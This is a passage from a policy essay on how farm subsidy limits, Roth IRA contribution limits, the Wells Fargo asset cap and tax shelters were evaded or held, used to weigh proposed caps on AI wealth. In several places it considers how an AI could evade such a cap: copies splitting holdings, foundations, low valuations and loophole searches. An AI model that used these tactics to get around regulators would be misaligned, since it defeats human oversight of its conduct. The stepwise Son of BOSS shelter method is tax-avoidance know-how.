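Another large farm kept its access to extra payment limits by removing the one partner who wasn't a relative. By 2017, family operations made up 17 of the 20 highest-paid partnerships and joint ventures.

In 2018 Congress added first cousins, nieces and nephews to the definition of family. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to cost only $4 million a year, so the change by itself was a small loophole. USDA's reversal of a tighter rule is more revealing. In August 2020 it applied the minimum-hours requirement for managers to family farms too. By November, Schnepf and Stubbs report, it had called the change inadvertent and reversed it.

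Congress had also provided a way to collect some subsidies outside the limit, so farmers needed no clever reading of the law to do it. Suppose a farmer has borrowed $500,000 from the government against a crop that is now worth $400,000. The farmer can settle the loan for $400,000 and keep the crop, a gain of $100,000. In 2004 that gain counted towards the limit if the farmer repaid in cash, but not if the farmer bought government certificates and exchanged them for the crop.

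The biggest change came in 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised the limit from $125,000 to $155,000 and linked it to inflation, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Reviewing the Agricultural Provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The act also gave each owner of a limited liability company (LLC), and of many corporations, a separate limit, as partners already had. Previously, all the owners of an LLC shared one limit because the LLC protected them from the farm's debts. Farmers who wanted more limits had to form a partnership and risk being liable for its debts, although they could reduce that risk by making every partner an LLC. In 2012, one Louisiana partnership had 22 members, all LLCs.

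Tidgren's *USDA Issues New Payment Limitation and Eligibility Rules* (2026) dates the regulations that put this into effect to 2 June 2026. RFD-TV's *USDA Rule Changes Farm Payment Limits for Entities* (2026) reports a provisional limit of $164,000 for the year and says that paid labour and management now count towards qualifying. An LLC with eight active owners could once collect $125,000 and can now collect up to $1,312,000. Larson's *Payment and Tax Changes in OBBBA* quotes a USDA undersecretary who promised to waive the usual June deadline to give farms time to rearrange their business entities.

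Skilled planning explains some of this history, including the three-way split, the overpriced loans and the consultants' paperwork. But most of the money that escaped the cap did so through a simple method that Congress had known about since at least 1987. Legislators received repeated audits and chose to exempt families, then to define families more broadly, then to extend the partnership rule to other businesses. Some of them thought large farms deserved support too. The farm limits are therefore poor evidence that planners can defeat a legislature that wants its cap to hold.

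Farm payment limits show that a cap gives the people it restricts a reason to lobby. An AI could not vote, but its lenders, landlords and customers could, and they would gain if it were allowed to own more. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AI spending on political influence, but that ban would not cover these people acting for themselves.

### Splitting a business to save tax

Splitting also happens where lawmakers have tried harder to stop it. Kazuki Onji looked for signs of it under Japan's value-added tax (VAT) in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009). When the tax began in 1989, firms with annual sales of up to ¥500 million could use a simplified calculation, which assumed that most of their revenue went on taxable purchases. This calculation reduced the tax for firms with high margins. A large firm could qualify by turning its divisions into separate companies,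 each below the threshold.

Onji found that firms clustered just below the threshold after the tax began, as one would expect if large firms were splitting. The clustering doesn't prove that they split, because some firms may have held back their sales or under-reported them. It is still useful evidence because it covers many firms, not just a few that an auditor found suspicious.

British VAT law has a standard aimed at this kind of splitting. A business must register for VAT when its taxable turnover passes a threshold, which has been £90,000 a year since April 2024. A couple who run a pub with sales of £150,000 might put the bar in one spouse's name and the kitchen in the other's, so that each has sales of £75,000 and neither has to register. The Value Added Tax Act 1994 lets the tax authority direct that the two count as one business if the separation is artificial. Officials look for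 financial, economic and organisational links, such as shared money, customers, staff or premises. Until Parliament changed the law in 1997, they also had to show that avoiding registration was a main reason for the split.

A test like this could count five AI copies with a common bank account and common customers as one holder, without catching every other copy that shares their weights. But a British direction takes effect no earlier than the day officials make it, so the couple keep whatever they saved before then. Officials must also name each business the direction covers, and an AI could start another copy the next day, far more easily than a couple could divide their pub again.

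## Retirement accounts: a contribution limit defeated by valuation and by form

Large farms multiplied their payment limits by adding recipients, but some rich Americans have got around the contribution limit on a type of retirement account without adding anyone.

Savers pay income tax on money before putting it into a Roth individual retirement account, or Roth IRA, then owe nothing on the growth or on withdrawals after age 59 and a half. To stop the rich from getting most of the benefit, Congress limited contributions when it created the account in 1997. In 1999 a saver could contribute at most $2,000 a year, and single people with incomes above $110,000 could not contribute at all. The limit for 2026 is $7,500, or $8,600 for older savers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Congress set no limit on how large an account could grow.

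### Shares without a market price

The average Roth account held $39,108 at the end of 2018, according to ProPublica's *Lord of the Roths* (2021). The investigation drew on confidential tax records and found that Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, had a Roth account worth $5 billion.

In January 1999 Thiel was chairman and chief executive of the months-old company that became PayPal. His income that year was $73,263, low enough for him to use a Roth account. He bought 1.7 million of the company's shares for $1,700, a tenth of a cent each, and held them in the account, to which he never contributed again.

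| End of year | Balance of the Thiel account |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $1,664 |
| 2000 | $3.8 million |
| 2002 | $28.5 million |
| 2008 | $870 million |
| 2019 | $5 billion |

The account sold its PayPal shares in 2002, when eBay bought the company, and put the proceeds into other young companies, including Facebook.

A retirement account may not buy an asset for less than its true value, because the discount would be a hidden contribution. Thiel's 1.7 million shares fit under the limit of $2,000 a year only if each was worth less than about 0.12 cents. PayPal later told regulators that it had sold shares like these to employees "below fair value". Victor Fleischer, who wrote *Regulatory Arbitrage*, told ProPublica that buying them at such a discount through a Roth account would be indefensible. The founder of Pensco, the firm that held the account, called the purchase "very legitimate". The Internal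 Revenue Service (IRS) began auditing Thiel in 2011 and closed the audit years later without charging more tax, but the records don't show whether it examined the account.

Later investments suggested that the price was too low. Within about a month of the purchase, investors paid $500,000 for a stake in the company, and by August they had put in another $4.5 million. At the end of the year, Pensco still reported the account as worth $1,664, because it relied on companies to value their own shares.

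Even so, what the investors paid doesn't show what Thiel's shares were worth in January. Investors in start-ups usually get shares that pay out before the founders' shares if the company fails. The value of a new company also depends mostly on its chance of success, which nobody can observe. Suppose a stake will be worth $20 million if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. A valuer who thinks the company has one chance in 10,000 will price the stake at $2,000, and one who thinks it has one chance in 100 will price it at $200,000. The company's success wouldn't prove the first valuer wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

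The low share price also explains only part of the $5 billion. If the shares had cost ten times as much, $2,000 would have bought 200,000 of them, and with the same percentage returns afterwards, the account would still have reached about $590 million. Ted Weschler, an investment manager at Berkshire Hathaway, had $264.4 million in a Roth account in 2018, and told ProPublica that it came from publicly traded investments. So a perfectly enforced contribution limit would have made the Thiel account much smaller, but still very large.

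### Rules against self-dealing

Section 4975 of the tax code is meant to stop owners from trading with their own retirement accounts. Owners may not sell property to the account, lend it money or use its assets for their own benefit. The ban also covers close relatives and companies in which these people own half or more. A breach ends the account's tax-free status.

The ownership test sets a fixed threshold, and a founder with 49 per cent of a company may fall below it. Even a founder who will own the whole company may avoid the ban when the company is new. In *Swanson v. Commissioner* (1996), the Tax Court held that a new company has no owners until it sells its first shares, so the ban did not stop an account from buying them.

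The IRS once recommended that Congress ban retirement accounts from holding assets without a public market, but Congress did not act. The forms that account providers file now show whether an account holds private shares, though ProPublica found in 2021 that they left out the company's name and the price per share. IRS officials told congressional investigators that challenging a valuation is slow and expensive. Founders still put their shares into Roth accounts. Wilson Sonsini warns clients who do this to prepare for a dispute over the value, and Blockworks' *When $100M isn’t enough* describes a company that helps crypto founders put tokens they haven't yet launched into Roth accounts.

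### How many very large accounts there are

GAO found that more than 9,000 taxpayers had at least $5 million in individual retirement accounts in 2011, as ThinkAdvisor's *Mega-IRAs Long Overdue for a Crackdown* (2021) reports. About 300 had more than $25 million. These figures include traditional accounts, whose owners deduct contributions from their taxable income and pay tax on withdrawals.

*Revenue Estimate* (Barthold, 2021), from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, gives later figures, for 2019. They add up to 28,615 taxpayers with at least $5 million in retirement accounts, of whom 497 had at least $25 million. In Roth accounts alone, 2,993 taxpayers had at least $5 million, and the 156 largest holders had $15.6 billion in total. Thiel's $5 billion would be about a third of that.

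*New Data Shows Prevalence of Mega-Retirement Accounts* (Office of Rep. Richard Neal, 2026) reports that 208 people held $85.1 billion at the end of 2024, an average of $409 million each. This estimate, the committee's newest, also covers employer plans, so it isn't directly comparable to earlier ones.

None of these counts shows how the accounts became so large. Some of their owners will have bought underpriced shares, while others invested well for decades or transferred money from generous employer plans.

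### The Benenson family's export company

The Benenson family got past the contribution limit without relying on a disputed price. They used a domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, which Congress created in 1971 to encourage exports. An exporter can pay a DISC a commission of up to 4 per cent of its export receipts or half its export profits, and deduct the payment from its taxable income. The DISC pays no corporate tax on the commission and needn't do any work for it. The IRS can't challenge the amount if it is within those percentages. This is a safe harbour, meaning conduct specified in law that is guaranteed to be treated as compliant.

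Exporters at first used DISCs to send untaxed profits to pension funds they controlled. Congress closed that gap in 1989 by charging tax-exempt holders the corporate rate on DISC dividends. That made DISCs unattractive to traditional retirement accounts, because their owners would pay tax again on withdrawals. Congress weakened that deterrent in 1997 by creating the Roth account, which has no tax on withdrawals.

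The family controlled Summa Holdings, a group of manufacturers with export sales. Its plan had four steps:

1. In January 2002 the two sons each put $3,500 into a Roth account, and each account paid $1,500 for half of a new DISC, JC Export.
2. On the same day the accounts exchanged their JC Export shares for shares in JC Holding, an ordinary company that would handle the tax and paperwork.
3. Summa's subsidiaries paid commissions to JC Export, which passed the money to JC Holding as a dividend.
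4. JC Holding paid about a third of it in income tax and sent the rest to the two accounts as another dividend.

By the end of 2008 the accounts had received $5,182,314 this way. In 2008 alone they received $1,477,028, or about $739,000 per son. The contribution limit that year was $5,000, and both sons earned too much to contribute anything. The family still paid tax on the money before it reached the accounts, so it gained mainly from later untaxed growth.

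### Why the courts let it stand

In 2012 the IRS challenged the payments for 2008 under "substance over form", a judge-made doctrine that taxes a transaction according to what it really is, whatever the parties call it. The IRS said that Summa had really paid dividends to its owners, who had then contributed $1,119,503 to each son's account. Excess contributions are taxed at 6 per cent a year, so each son would owe about $67,000 for 2008. The family had agreed that its only reason for the plan was to get money into the accounts, where it could grow tax-free. In 2015 the Tax Court sided with the IRS.

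The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Sutton (2017), in *Summa Holdings v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, began by noting that both sides agreed every step complied with the tax code. He accepted that the IRS can look behind a false label. For example, if a family pays a company owned by its Roth accounts for services that nobody performs, the IRS may treat the payments as contributions. But Congress allows exporters to pay a DISC for doing nothing, so the Benensons had not used a false label.

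That left the IRS arguing that when two transactions have the same result, it may tax people as if they had chosen the one with the higher tax. Sutton answered with a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh. Someone who calls a dog a cow to collect a cow subsidy is not entitled to the money, but someone who buys a cow to collect it is. Sutton added that the IRS apparently never used the power it claimed to lower anyone's tax. He also doubted that Congress wanted to keep rich people out of Roth accounts, since it had voted to let them convert traditional accounts of any size into Roths, and he thought that if Congress had left a loophole by mistake, Congress should be the one to close it.

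The sons appealed to the First Circuit. In *Benenson v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Stahl (2018) paid more attention to purpose. Stahl thought the income limits suggested that Congress had people of more modest means in mind, but still ruled for the sons. Midpage's *Benenson v. Comm'r* notes a dissent arguing that the plan lacked substance and defeated the contribution limit. The parents won in the Second Circuit later that year. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled the same way in *Mazzei v. Commissioner*, which involved Roth accounts and another export company of a kind Congress had created.

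These rulings are good evidence that a standard may fail to protect a limit even when the taxpayer admits the motive. They are weaker evidence about standards written by a legislature, because judges made this doctrine and were reluctant to use it against a detailed statute. Congress wrote an economic substance test into the tax code in 2010, too late to apply to these payments. A cap on AI wealth could still face a similar problem. If one statute capped what an AI may own and another allowed AIs to set up foundations, a court might decide that an AI with ten foundations had simply used the second statute.

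The IRS never challenged the price of the shares, though it might have done better if it had. The accounts paid $3,000 in total for shares that brought in more than $5 million, and the IRS had warned in 2004 about plans that used unfair prices to shift value into Roth accounts. But the family could have replied that JC Export was an empty company on the day of the sale, with no right to any commission.

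The plan worked because of how a 1971 law, a 1989 fix and an account introduced in 1997 interacted. An AI could search for combinations like this with little effort.

### Attempts to cap the total

Several politicians have tried to limit how much the accounts may hold. The Obama administration proposed a cap of a little over $3 million on a person's total tax-favoured retirement savings, according to Morningstar's *The super rich use 401(k)s and IRAs to sidestep taxes*. In 2016 Senator Ron Wyden proposed making owners of Roth accounts worth more than $5 million withdraw money. Neither proposal became law.

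After the ProPublica investigation, House Democrats put a $10 million limit into the Build Back Better bill. An early draft would also have stopped accounts from investing in companies that their owners ran, but the sponsors dropped that part. The House passed the bill in November 2021, and it died in the Senate. A much milder change did become law, which Fortune's *Peter Thiel’s $5 billion tax-free account spurred a new 401(k) rule* (2025) traces to Wyden's reaction to the Thiel story. It makes higher earners over 50 pay tax up front on some extra contributions to workplace plans, but it doesn't cap account balances.

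Wyden and Representative Richard Neal introduced a new bill, Wyden (2026), in July 2026. It would total a person's retirement accounts at the end of each year. Someone with more than $10 million could not contribute to an individual account and would have to withdraw half of the excess. Roth money would have to come out faster once the total passed $20 million, so an owner with $5 billion in a Roth account would have to withdraw nearly all of it in the first year. The withdrawals wouldn't start until 2034.

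The bill applies only to people whose income is above a threshold, which is $400,000 for a single person. Growth inside a Roth account doesn't count as income, so an owner who lived on borrowed money could have a huge account and still fall below the threshold. The bill also sets no method for valuing assets that have no market price.

### Valuing everything every year

A cap on total wealth, such as the $10 million clause, solves the problem of assets entering an account at a low price. It would have caught the Thiel account by 2002 at the latest, when PayPal went public and its shares had a market price, regardless of what they had cost in 1999.

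But a total cap requires valuing everything the holder owns each time the regulator checks, while a contribution limit requires valuing only what goes into the account, when it goes in. Suppose an AI owns a private software company that honest valuers put at anywhere between $6 million and $40 million. The AI could hire several of them and report the lowest figure without lying. It could also choose to own assets that are hard to value. The test of AI loophole-finding discussed later leaves out valuation schemes, so the evidence on this point comes from human cases.

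Splitting an asset can also lower its value on paper. American estate-tax valuers often discount a minority stake in a private company because its owner can't control the company or easily sell the stake. If five copies of an AI each own a fifth of a company worth $70 million, each stake is worth $14 million before the discount. A 30 per cent discount reduces that to $9.8 million, just under the cap.

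A legislature could let AIs own only assets with a public price, much as the IRS wanted for retirement accounts. That would make the cap far easier to apply, but an AI could not own the business it ran unless the shares traded on an exchange. In the 1960s, the economist Arnold Harberger suggested another approach, in which owners declare the value of their property and anyone may buy it at that price. An AI that declared $9 million for a company worth $40 million would soon lose it. An honest AI that had underestimated its company might lose it too, which would weaken the secure property rights that Salib and Goldstein think give an AI reason to cooperate.

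## The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's assets: a fixed cap that held

Farmers and investors found ways around their limits, but Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, spent more than seven years under a fixed cap and, as far as public evidence shows, stayed within it. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises banking groups, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) put that size at $1.95 trillion in assets.

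The Federal Reserve imposed the cap to punish Wells Fargo after employees opened accounts that customers had never asked for and other abuses later came to light. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. Officials called the sanction unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Banned From Growing by Fed After Repeat Scandals* (2018).

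### What the order counted

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) sets the limit in one paragraph, which addresses several of the gaps in the $10 million clause.

The cap applies to "total consolidated assets". Consolidated accounts treat a parent company and everything it controls as one business. If Wells Fargo had set up ten subsidiaries and moved $20 billion into each, the total would have stayed the same.

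The order also counts assets without subtracting debts, which matters because a bank borrows most of its money. When a customer deposits $1 million, the bank has $1 million more in cash but owes the customer $1 million, so its total assets rise and its net worth stays the same. Wells Fargo therefore could not have grown by borrowing, but an AI under a cap on net worth could.

The Federal Reserve tested compliance by averaging the bank's assets over the current quarter and the one before. Averaging largely defeats the year-end repayment. An AI that cut its holdings from $30 million to $10 million for three days would lower a six-month daily average by only about $330,000. Averaging also keeps a brief jump in assets from putting an honest holder in breach.

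To get the cap removed, Wells Fargo had to write plans to improve its directors' oversight and its control of risk, have them accepted, carry them out and complete an outside review. The Federal Reserve decided whether all this was satisfactory, and could add further restrictions if progress was too slow. The bank gave up its right to challenge the order in court, and could exceed the limit only with prior written approval.

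### How close the bank came

Wells Fargo started shrinking parts of its business almost at once. In the first quarter of 2018 it pushed out $15 billion of financial institutions' deposits, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. It ended 2018 about 3 per cent below the limit and 2019 about 1 per cent below.

When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, companies borrowed on credit lines that the bank had already promised them, which added loans to its balance sheet, and customers deposited more cash. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive, said that the bank had kept a cushion but had not expected growth on this scale. American Banker's *Wells Fargo struggling to stay under asset cap amid pandemic, CEO says* reports that the bank took "substantial actions", including moving some deposits outside the company.

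Wells Fargo also sold assets. Banks often pay a large company's suppliers early, which gives the bank a claim on the company that it collects 30 to 90 days later. Wells Fargo sold about 10 per cent more of these claims than usual, according to a source quoted in Fox Business' *Wells Fargo sold assets to stay under Fed asset cap*. The article also reports, based on regulatory filings, that the bank had "narrowly stayed under" the cap for two quarters.

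The annual report from Wells Fargo (2020) shows what changed over the year:

| | End of 2019 | End of 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $1,928bn | $1,955bn | +1% |
| Loans | $962bn | $888bn | −8% |
| Deposits, corporate and investment bank | $261bn | $203bn | −22% |
| Trading-related assets, corporate and investment bank | $229bn | $192bn | −16% |
| Deposits, consumer bank | $647bn | $785bn | +21% |
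| Money market funds managed for clients | $131bn | $197bn | +51% |
| Mortgages serviced for other owners | $1,063bn | $857bn | −19% |

The bank attributed the falls in corporate deposits and trading assets to the cap, but the fall in loans mainly to weak demand and early repayment. Its year-end total was slightly above the $1.95 trillion limit. This was not a breach, because the test used an average and the bank could exclude $10.1 billion of emergency loans. Its assets averaged $1,943.5 billion over 2020, less than half a per cent below the limit.

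Those emergency loans were the one exception to the cap. Congress had created the Paycheck Protection Program to lend to small businesses so they could keep paying their staff. Michelle Price of Reuters reported that Wells Fargo had limited itself to $10 billion of applications because of the cap. On 8 April the Federal Reserve (2020) agreed not to count towards the cap any loans under this programme or another that the Fed was about to open. In return, the bank had to give its benefits from these loans to the Treasury or non-profit organisations.

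Planners can usually exploit exceptions, as Katz and Sandroni's theory predicts, but Wells Fargo had little reason to exploit the one for Paycheck Protection loans. The government defined which loans qualified, and the bank could not keep the fees. By the end of the year, it had made only $10.5 billion of these loans, barely more than it had been ready to make without the exception.

### Whether anything leaked

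The cap didn't count anything that the bank managed or arranged but didn't own, so a planner would have looked there first. Money market funds are the most suspicious line in the table, because they hold cash much as a deposit does, but the money belongs to the funds' investors. The bank could have moved a corporate depositor's $100 million into one of its own funds, which would have taken the money off its balance sheet while it still earned a fee.

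Some of that may have happened. But the annual report doesn't link the funds' growth to the cap, and nervous investors across the country were moving into money market funds in 2020. In February 2021 Wells Fargo agreed to sell the business that ran the funds, keeping a 9.9 per cent stake. It would be unlikely to have done that if it was using the funds to get round the cap.

Other figures give little sign that the bank moved business off its balance sheet. The value of the mortgages it serviced for others fell in both 2019 and 2020, and it earmarked about the same share of its new mortgages for sale in 2020 as in 2018. This suggests it was not avoiding the cap by making more mortgages to sell to other investors and collecting fees for handling the payments. Income from sources other than interest rose from 42 per cent of revenue in 2018 to 45 per cent in 2020, but only because interest income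 fell faster. These figures cover just the first three years of the cap, and at a bank this size, a few billion dollars of arrangements to get around it could go unnoticed in them.

No public report appears to show that Wells Fargo breached the cap or used a scheme to keep assets it controlled out of the count. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so the Federal Reserve might have stopped such a scheme without outsiders knowing.

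The better evidence is that the cap held the bank back. Wells Fargo still reported assets of about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2024, while its large American competitors grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. After the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, the group's main bank grew by 9.2 per cent in the year to mid-2026, according to EconoMonitor's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (2026) reports that lending was still growing that autumn. If the bank had found a good substitute for owning assets, it would have had less reason to start buying them again.

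It is harder to say whether the cap served its purpose. The Federal Reserve wanted to stop a badly run bank from expanding, and total assets are only a rough measure of expansion. If employees had opened another million accounts without customers' permission, each holding $500, the bank's assets would have grown by $500 million, or about 0.03 per cent of the limit. A cap on AI wealth would have less of this problem, because wealth is what it is meant to limit.

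### Why it held

The cap may have held because the order applied to a single holder. Farm subsidy limits depend on who counts as a farmer, so a farm can multiply its allowance by recruiting relatives. Wells Fargo had no similar way to raise its cap. But a limit on a single holder can still fail, as it did with Thiel's retirement account because of how the account's shares were priced.

Good accounts helped with that. A bank owns mostly loans, bonds and cash, which are much easier to value than shares in a start-up, and an independent auditor checks its annual figures. But consolidation has a long history of abuse. In December 2007 Citigroup took onto its balance sheet $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had sponsored, which the accounting rules had let it leave out. In 2009 the American standard-setters tightened the test for consolidation, which now depends on who has the power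 to direct the activities that matter most to an entity's results, and who stands to gain or lose significantly from them.

That test is a standard, so although the $1.95 trillion cap was a bright line, accountants had to use judgement to decide which assets counted toward it. They apply the same test to every large company, whether or not it faces a cap, so the Federal Reserve could rely on years of practice instead of inventing a definition of "control" for one bank.

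The Federal Reserve also had examiners who could ask for any document. Their presence can't fully explain why the cap held, because supervisors had been watching Wells Fargo during the scandals too. According to the 2018 order, they had already identified weaknesses in its risk controls that the bank still hadn't fully corrected. Examiners also need a way to make the bank care about the problems they find.

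The cap itself gave the bank a reason not to evade it, since the Federal Reserve could leave it in place for as long as it was dissatisfied. Suppose the bank had found a way to hold an extra $20 billion outside the count. It earned about 1 per cent on its assets in 2019, so the scheme might have brought in $200 million a year. Suppose also that the cap was costing the bank $4 billion a year in lost profit (an invented figure), and that discovery would have kept the cap in place for one more year. If we ignore other costs, the scheme would have been profitable only if the chance of discovery in a given year was below 5 per cent.

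To keep the cap in place, the Federal Reserve only had to remain unsatisfied with how Wells Fargo managed its affairs, and the bank had given up its right to have a court review the order. In the Benenson cases, by contrast, the tax authority had to persuade judges that a plan which obeyed the tax code was still improper, and it lost.

The bank's treatment of the order's wording hints at this. The order forbids Wells Fargo to "take any action" that would cause its assets to exceed the limit. When customers drew on existing credit lines in March 2020, a bold lawyer could have argued that the customers had caused the growth. There is no public sign that the bank tried this argument. It sold assets and turned deposits away, which cost it money, and it limited its emergency lending even though politicians liked that lending.

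Wells Fargo badly wanted the cap gone. By May 2020 its stock market value had fallen by $220 billion since the order, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo's market value is down $220 billion since Fed cap* (2020), though the pandemic had hurt all bank shares by then. When the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for its employees. Large farms would also like their payment limits removed, but they can't get them lifted by behaving well, so they have less to lose than Wells Fargo did by annoying the officials who apply them.

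The Federal Reserve (2025) announced the cap's removal on 3 June 2025. One of its governors, Barr (2025), credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*. He was partly praising his own institution, and one case isn't enough to separate the effects of causes that were all present at once. Still, each of the other supports has failed somewhere without the supervisor's power to prolong the cap, so that power was probably a major reason the cap held.

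The case is relevant to an AI planner because the threat of a longer cap would remain even if an AI made legal advice nearly free. Legal fees can't have protected the cap, since a bank that stood to gain $200 million a year could afford any lawyer it liked. But Wells Fargo's lawyers were human, so the case doesn't show whether a much better planner would have found a scheme that examiners would never notice.

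### What an AI holder could have

Consolidated accounts would cover some of the arrangements described earlier. If an AI controlled a foundation and benefited from its money, accountants might well add the foundation's assets to the AI's own. American accounting rules also now require tenants to record most leases longer than a year on their balance sheets, at roughly the present value of the rent. The twenty-year lease on a $40 million data centre would therefore take the AI far over a $10 million cap, while an hour of rented computing time wouldn't count. A planner could rent for twelve months at a time, but an accountant would have to judge whether renewal was reasonably certain.

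Accounting practice has no rule for counting copies of an AI as one holder. Accountants combine businesses when one controls another or they have a common owner. Two banks with different shareholders publish separate accounts even if their managers think exactly alike. Five copies of an AI, each owning its own business and none taking orders from the others, could likewise file five honest, fully audited sets of accounts at $10 million each.

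Close supervision works best with few holders. If each AI took a tenth of an official's time, a hundred AIs would need ten officials and a million would need 100,000. AI examiners could read accounts and activity logs at that scale, and an AI's records might be more complete than a bank's. Somebody would still have to handle the disputed cases, and the farm programmes show what happens when officials oversee thousands of holders and expect to lose on appeal.

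A legislature could recreate the threat of a longer cap by raising an AI's limit in steps. The limit might start at $10 million and rise to $20 million after three years if a regulator was satisfied with the AI's conduct. Lopez's limits on new entities would loosen in a similar way. The AI would then risk losing the increase whenever it tried to get around the cap. A permanent cap offers no such reward, so the regulator would have to threaten to take something away.

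Either way, the AI would depend on an official's opinion of it. In February 2018 Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident that it would satisfy the order. The deadline for the first outside review was 30 September 2018, but the cap lasted until May 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) did not end the rest of the order until March 2026. The bank had earned its punishment, but an AI that had done nothing wrong could face the same wait if its regulator was slow or mistaken.

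## American tax shelters and the economic substance doctrine

Wells Fargo gave up its right to challenge its cap in court. Most people who face a legal limit keep that right, so judges ultimately decide whether a plan that obeys the text of a rule should fail. The Benensons won because judges followed the text. In many other American tax cases, judges have used the economic substance doctrine to cancel the benefit of a plan even though every step complied with the tax code. The doctrine denies tax benefits to transactions that change little except the tax bill.

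### Six days in 1928

The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had sold them and paid her the proceeds, she would have owed tax on a dividend of about $133,000.

Instead she used a rule meant for companies that reorganise their businesses. LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering* gives the dates. On 18 September 1928, she created a new company, Averill. On the 21st, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to her. On the 24th, Averill dissolved and transferred the Monitor shares to her, and she sold them at once. After subtracting the shares' cost, she reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxed at a lower rate than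 a dividend.

The statute counted any transfer of a company's assets to another company as a reorganisation if the first company's shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory controlled Averill then, and shareholders owed no tax on shares they received under a plan of reorganisation. The tax tribunal that first heard the case ruled for her because it thought judges should read such a carefully drafted statute literally.

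In Gregory v. Helvering (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and it didn't hold Evelyn Gregory's motive against her. It asked whether her transaction was the kind of reorganisation Congress had in mind. The Court called the plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization", because a reorganisation rearranges a business and Averill, the company she had created for the plan, never had a business.

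Judges still disagree about what *Gregory* decided. The narrow reading is that the Court only interpreted the word "reorganization", while the broad reading is that courts may ignore any step whose only purpose is to save tax. A planner has much more room under the narrow reading, because many tax rules contain no word like "reorganization" for a judge to interpret.

### A loss that nobody suffered

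Gregory's plan served one person, but by the late 1990s accounting firms and banks were selling ready-made plans to hundreds of rich clients. One of the best-selling plans was "Son of BOSS", a successor to the "bond and option sales strategy" (BOSS) shelter.

The shelter depended on basis, which is roughly the amount tax law treats an owner as having paid for an asset. Someone who sells an asset for $100 when its basis is $150 can usually deduct a $50 loss. A partner's basis in a partnership rises with the partner's contributions and falls when others take over the partner's debts. A partner who contributes a building that cost $5 million and passes its $4 million mortgage on to the other partners has a basis of $1 million.

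The IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000) describes a version that used call options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and the seller must deliver if the buyer asks. Suppose an investor has just made $20 million by selling a business (the figures are invented, but the method is the one the IRS described):

1. She buys call options for $20 million and sells nearly identical ones for $19.8 million. The two sets almost cancel out, so the pair costs her $200,000.
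2. She puts both sets into a partnership, which takes over her obligation to deliver under the options she sold.
3. She counts the options she bought as a $20 million contribution and ignores the obligation, so she claims a basis of $20 million.
4. She sells her partnership interest for what it is really worth, about $200,000, and claims a loss of $19.8 million.

The loss cancels nearly all of her gain. She saves $3.96 million in tax at the 20 per cent rate that then applied to long-term gains. Apart from fees, she could lose at most the $200,000 she paid for the options.

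The promoters had a precedent for ignoring the obligation, absurd as that looks. In *Helmer v. Commissioner* (1975), the Tax Court had decided that a partnership's obligation under an option was not a liability for this purpose, since the holder might never use the option. The IRS had won that case against partners who wanted the obligation to count, but some 25 years later promoters used the ruling against the IRS. A planner who could read every old judgment would probably find others like it, because a ruling that raises tax in one situation may lower it in another.

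In a second version, a lender lent $3 million but called only $2 million of it principal, and recovered the rest through an inflated interest rate. When the partnership took over the loan, the investor subtracted $2 million of debt from $3 million of cash and claimed a basis of $1 million.

### How the IRS closed it

Promoters were selling Son of BOSS by late 1999. The IRS published its warning on 11 August 2000 (Tax Notes, *IRS Attacks More Shelters*, 2000). The notice disallowed the losses and put the shelter on an official list, which required promoters to register it and keep the names of their buyers. It didn't change the rule on basis. Congress told the Treasury to change that rule in December 2000, and the Treasury took until June 2003 to do so. The IRS's *Son of Boss Tax Shelter* (2003) says the new regulation applied retroactively to deals made after 18 October 1999.

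The notice also described promoters who told clients to run the fake loss and the real gain through the same trust and report only the small difference, so that nobody reading the tax return would see either figure. This is closer to evasion than avoidance, and the IRS warned that it could be a crime.

In May 2004 the IRS (2004) offered investors a settlement. By then it knew of several thousand transactions that had understated tax by more than $6 billion. Investors who accepted had to give up the whole loss and, unless they had already disclosed the deal, pay a penalty of 10 or 20 per cent, according to Accounting Today. Those who refused faced penalties of up to 40 per cent.

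By March 2005 the IRS had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 of the roughly 1,800 people it had identified. The Spokesman-Review's *Tax shelter crackdown nets billions* reports that some 400 others refused the settlement offer and 200 didn't qualify. The settlement eventually brought in about $4 billion, according to Financial Advisor. That total includes interest and penalties, but the $6 billion in missing tax doesn't, so the settlement left much of that tax to be pursued through audits and lawsuits.

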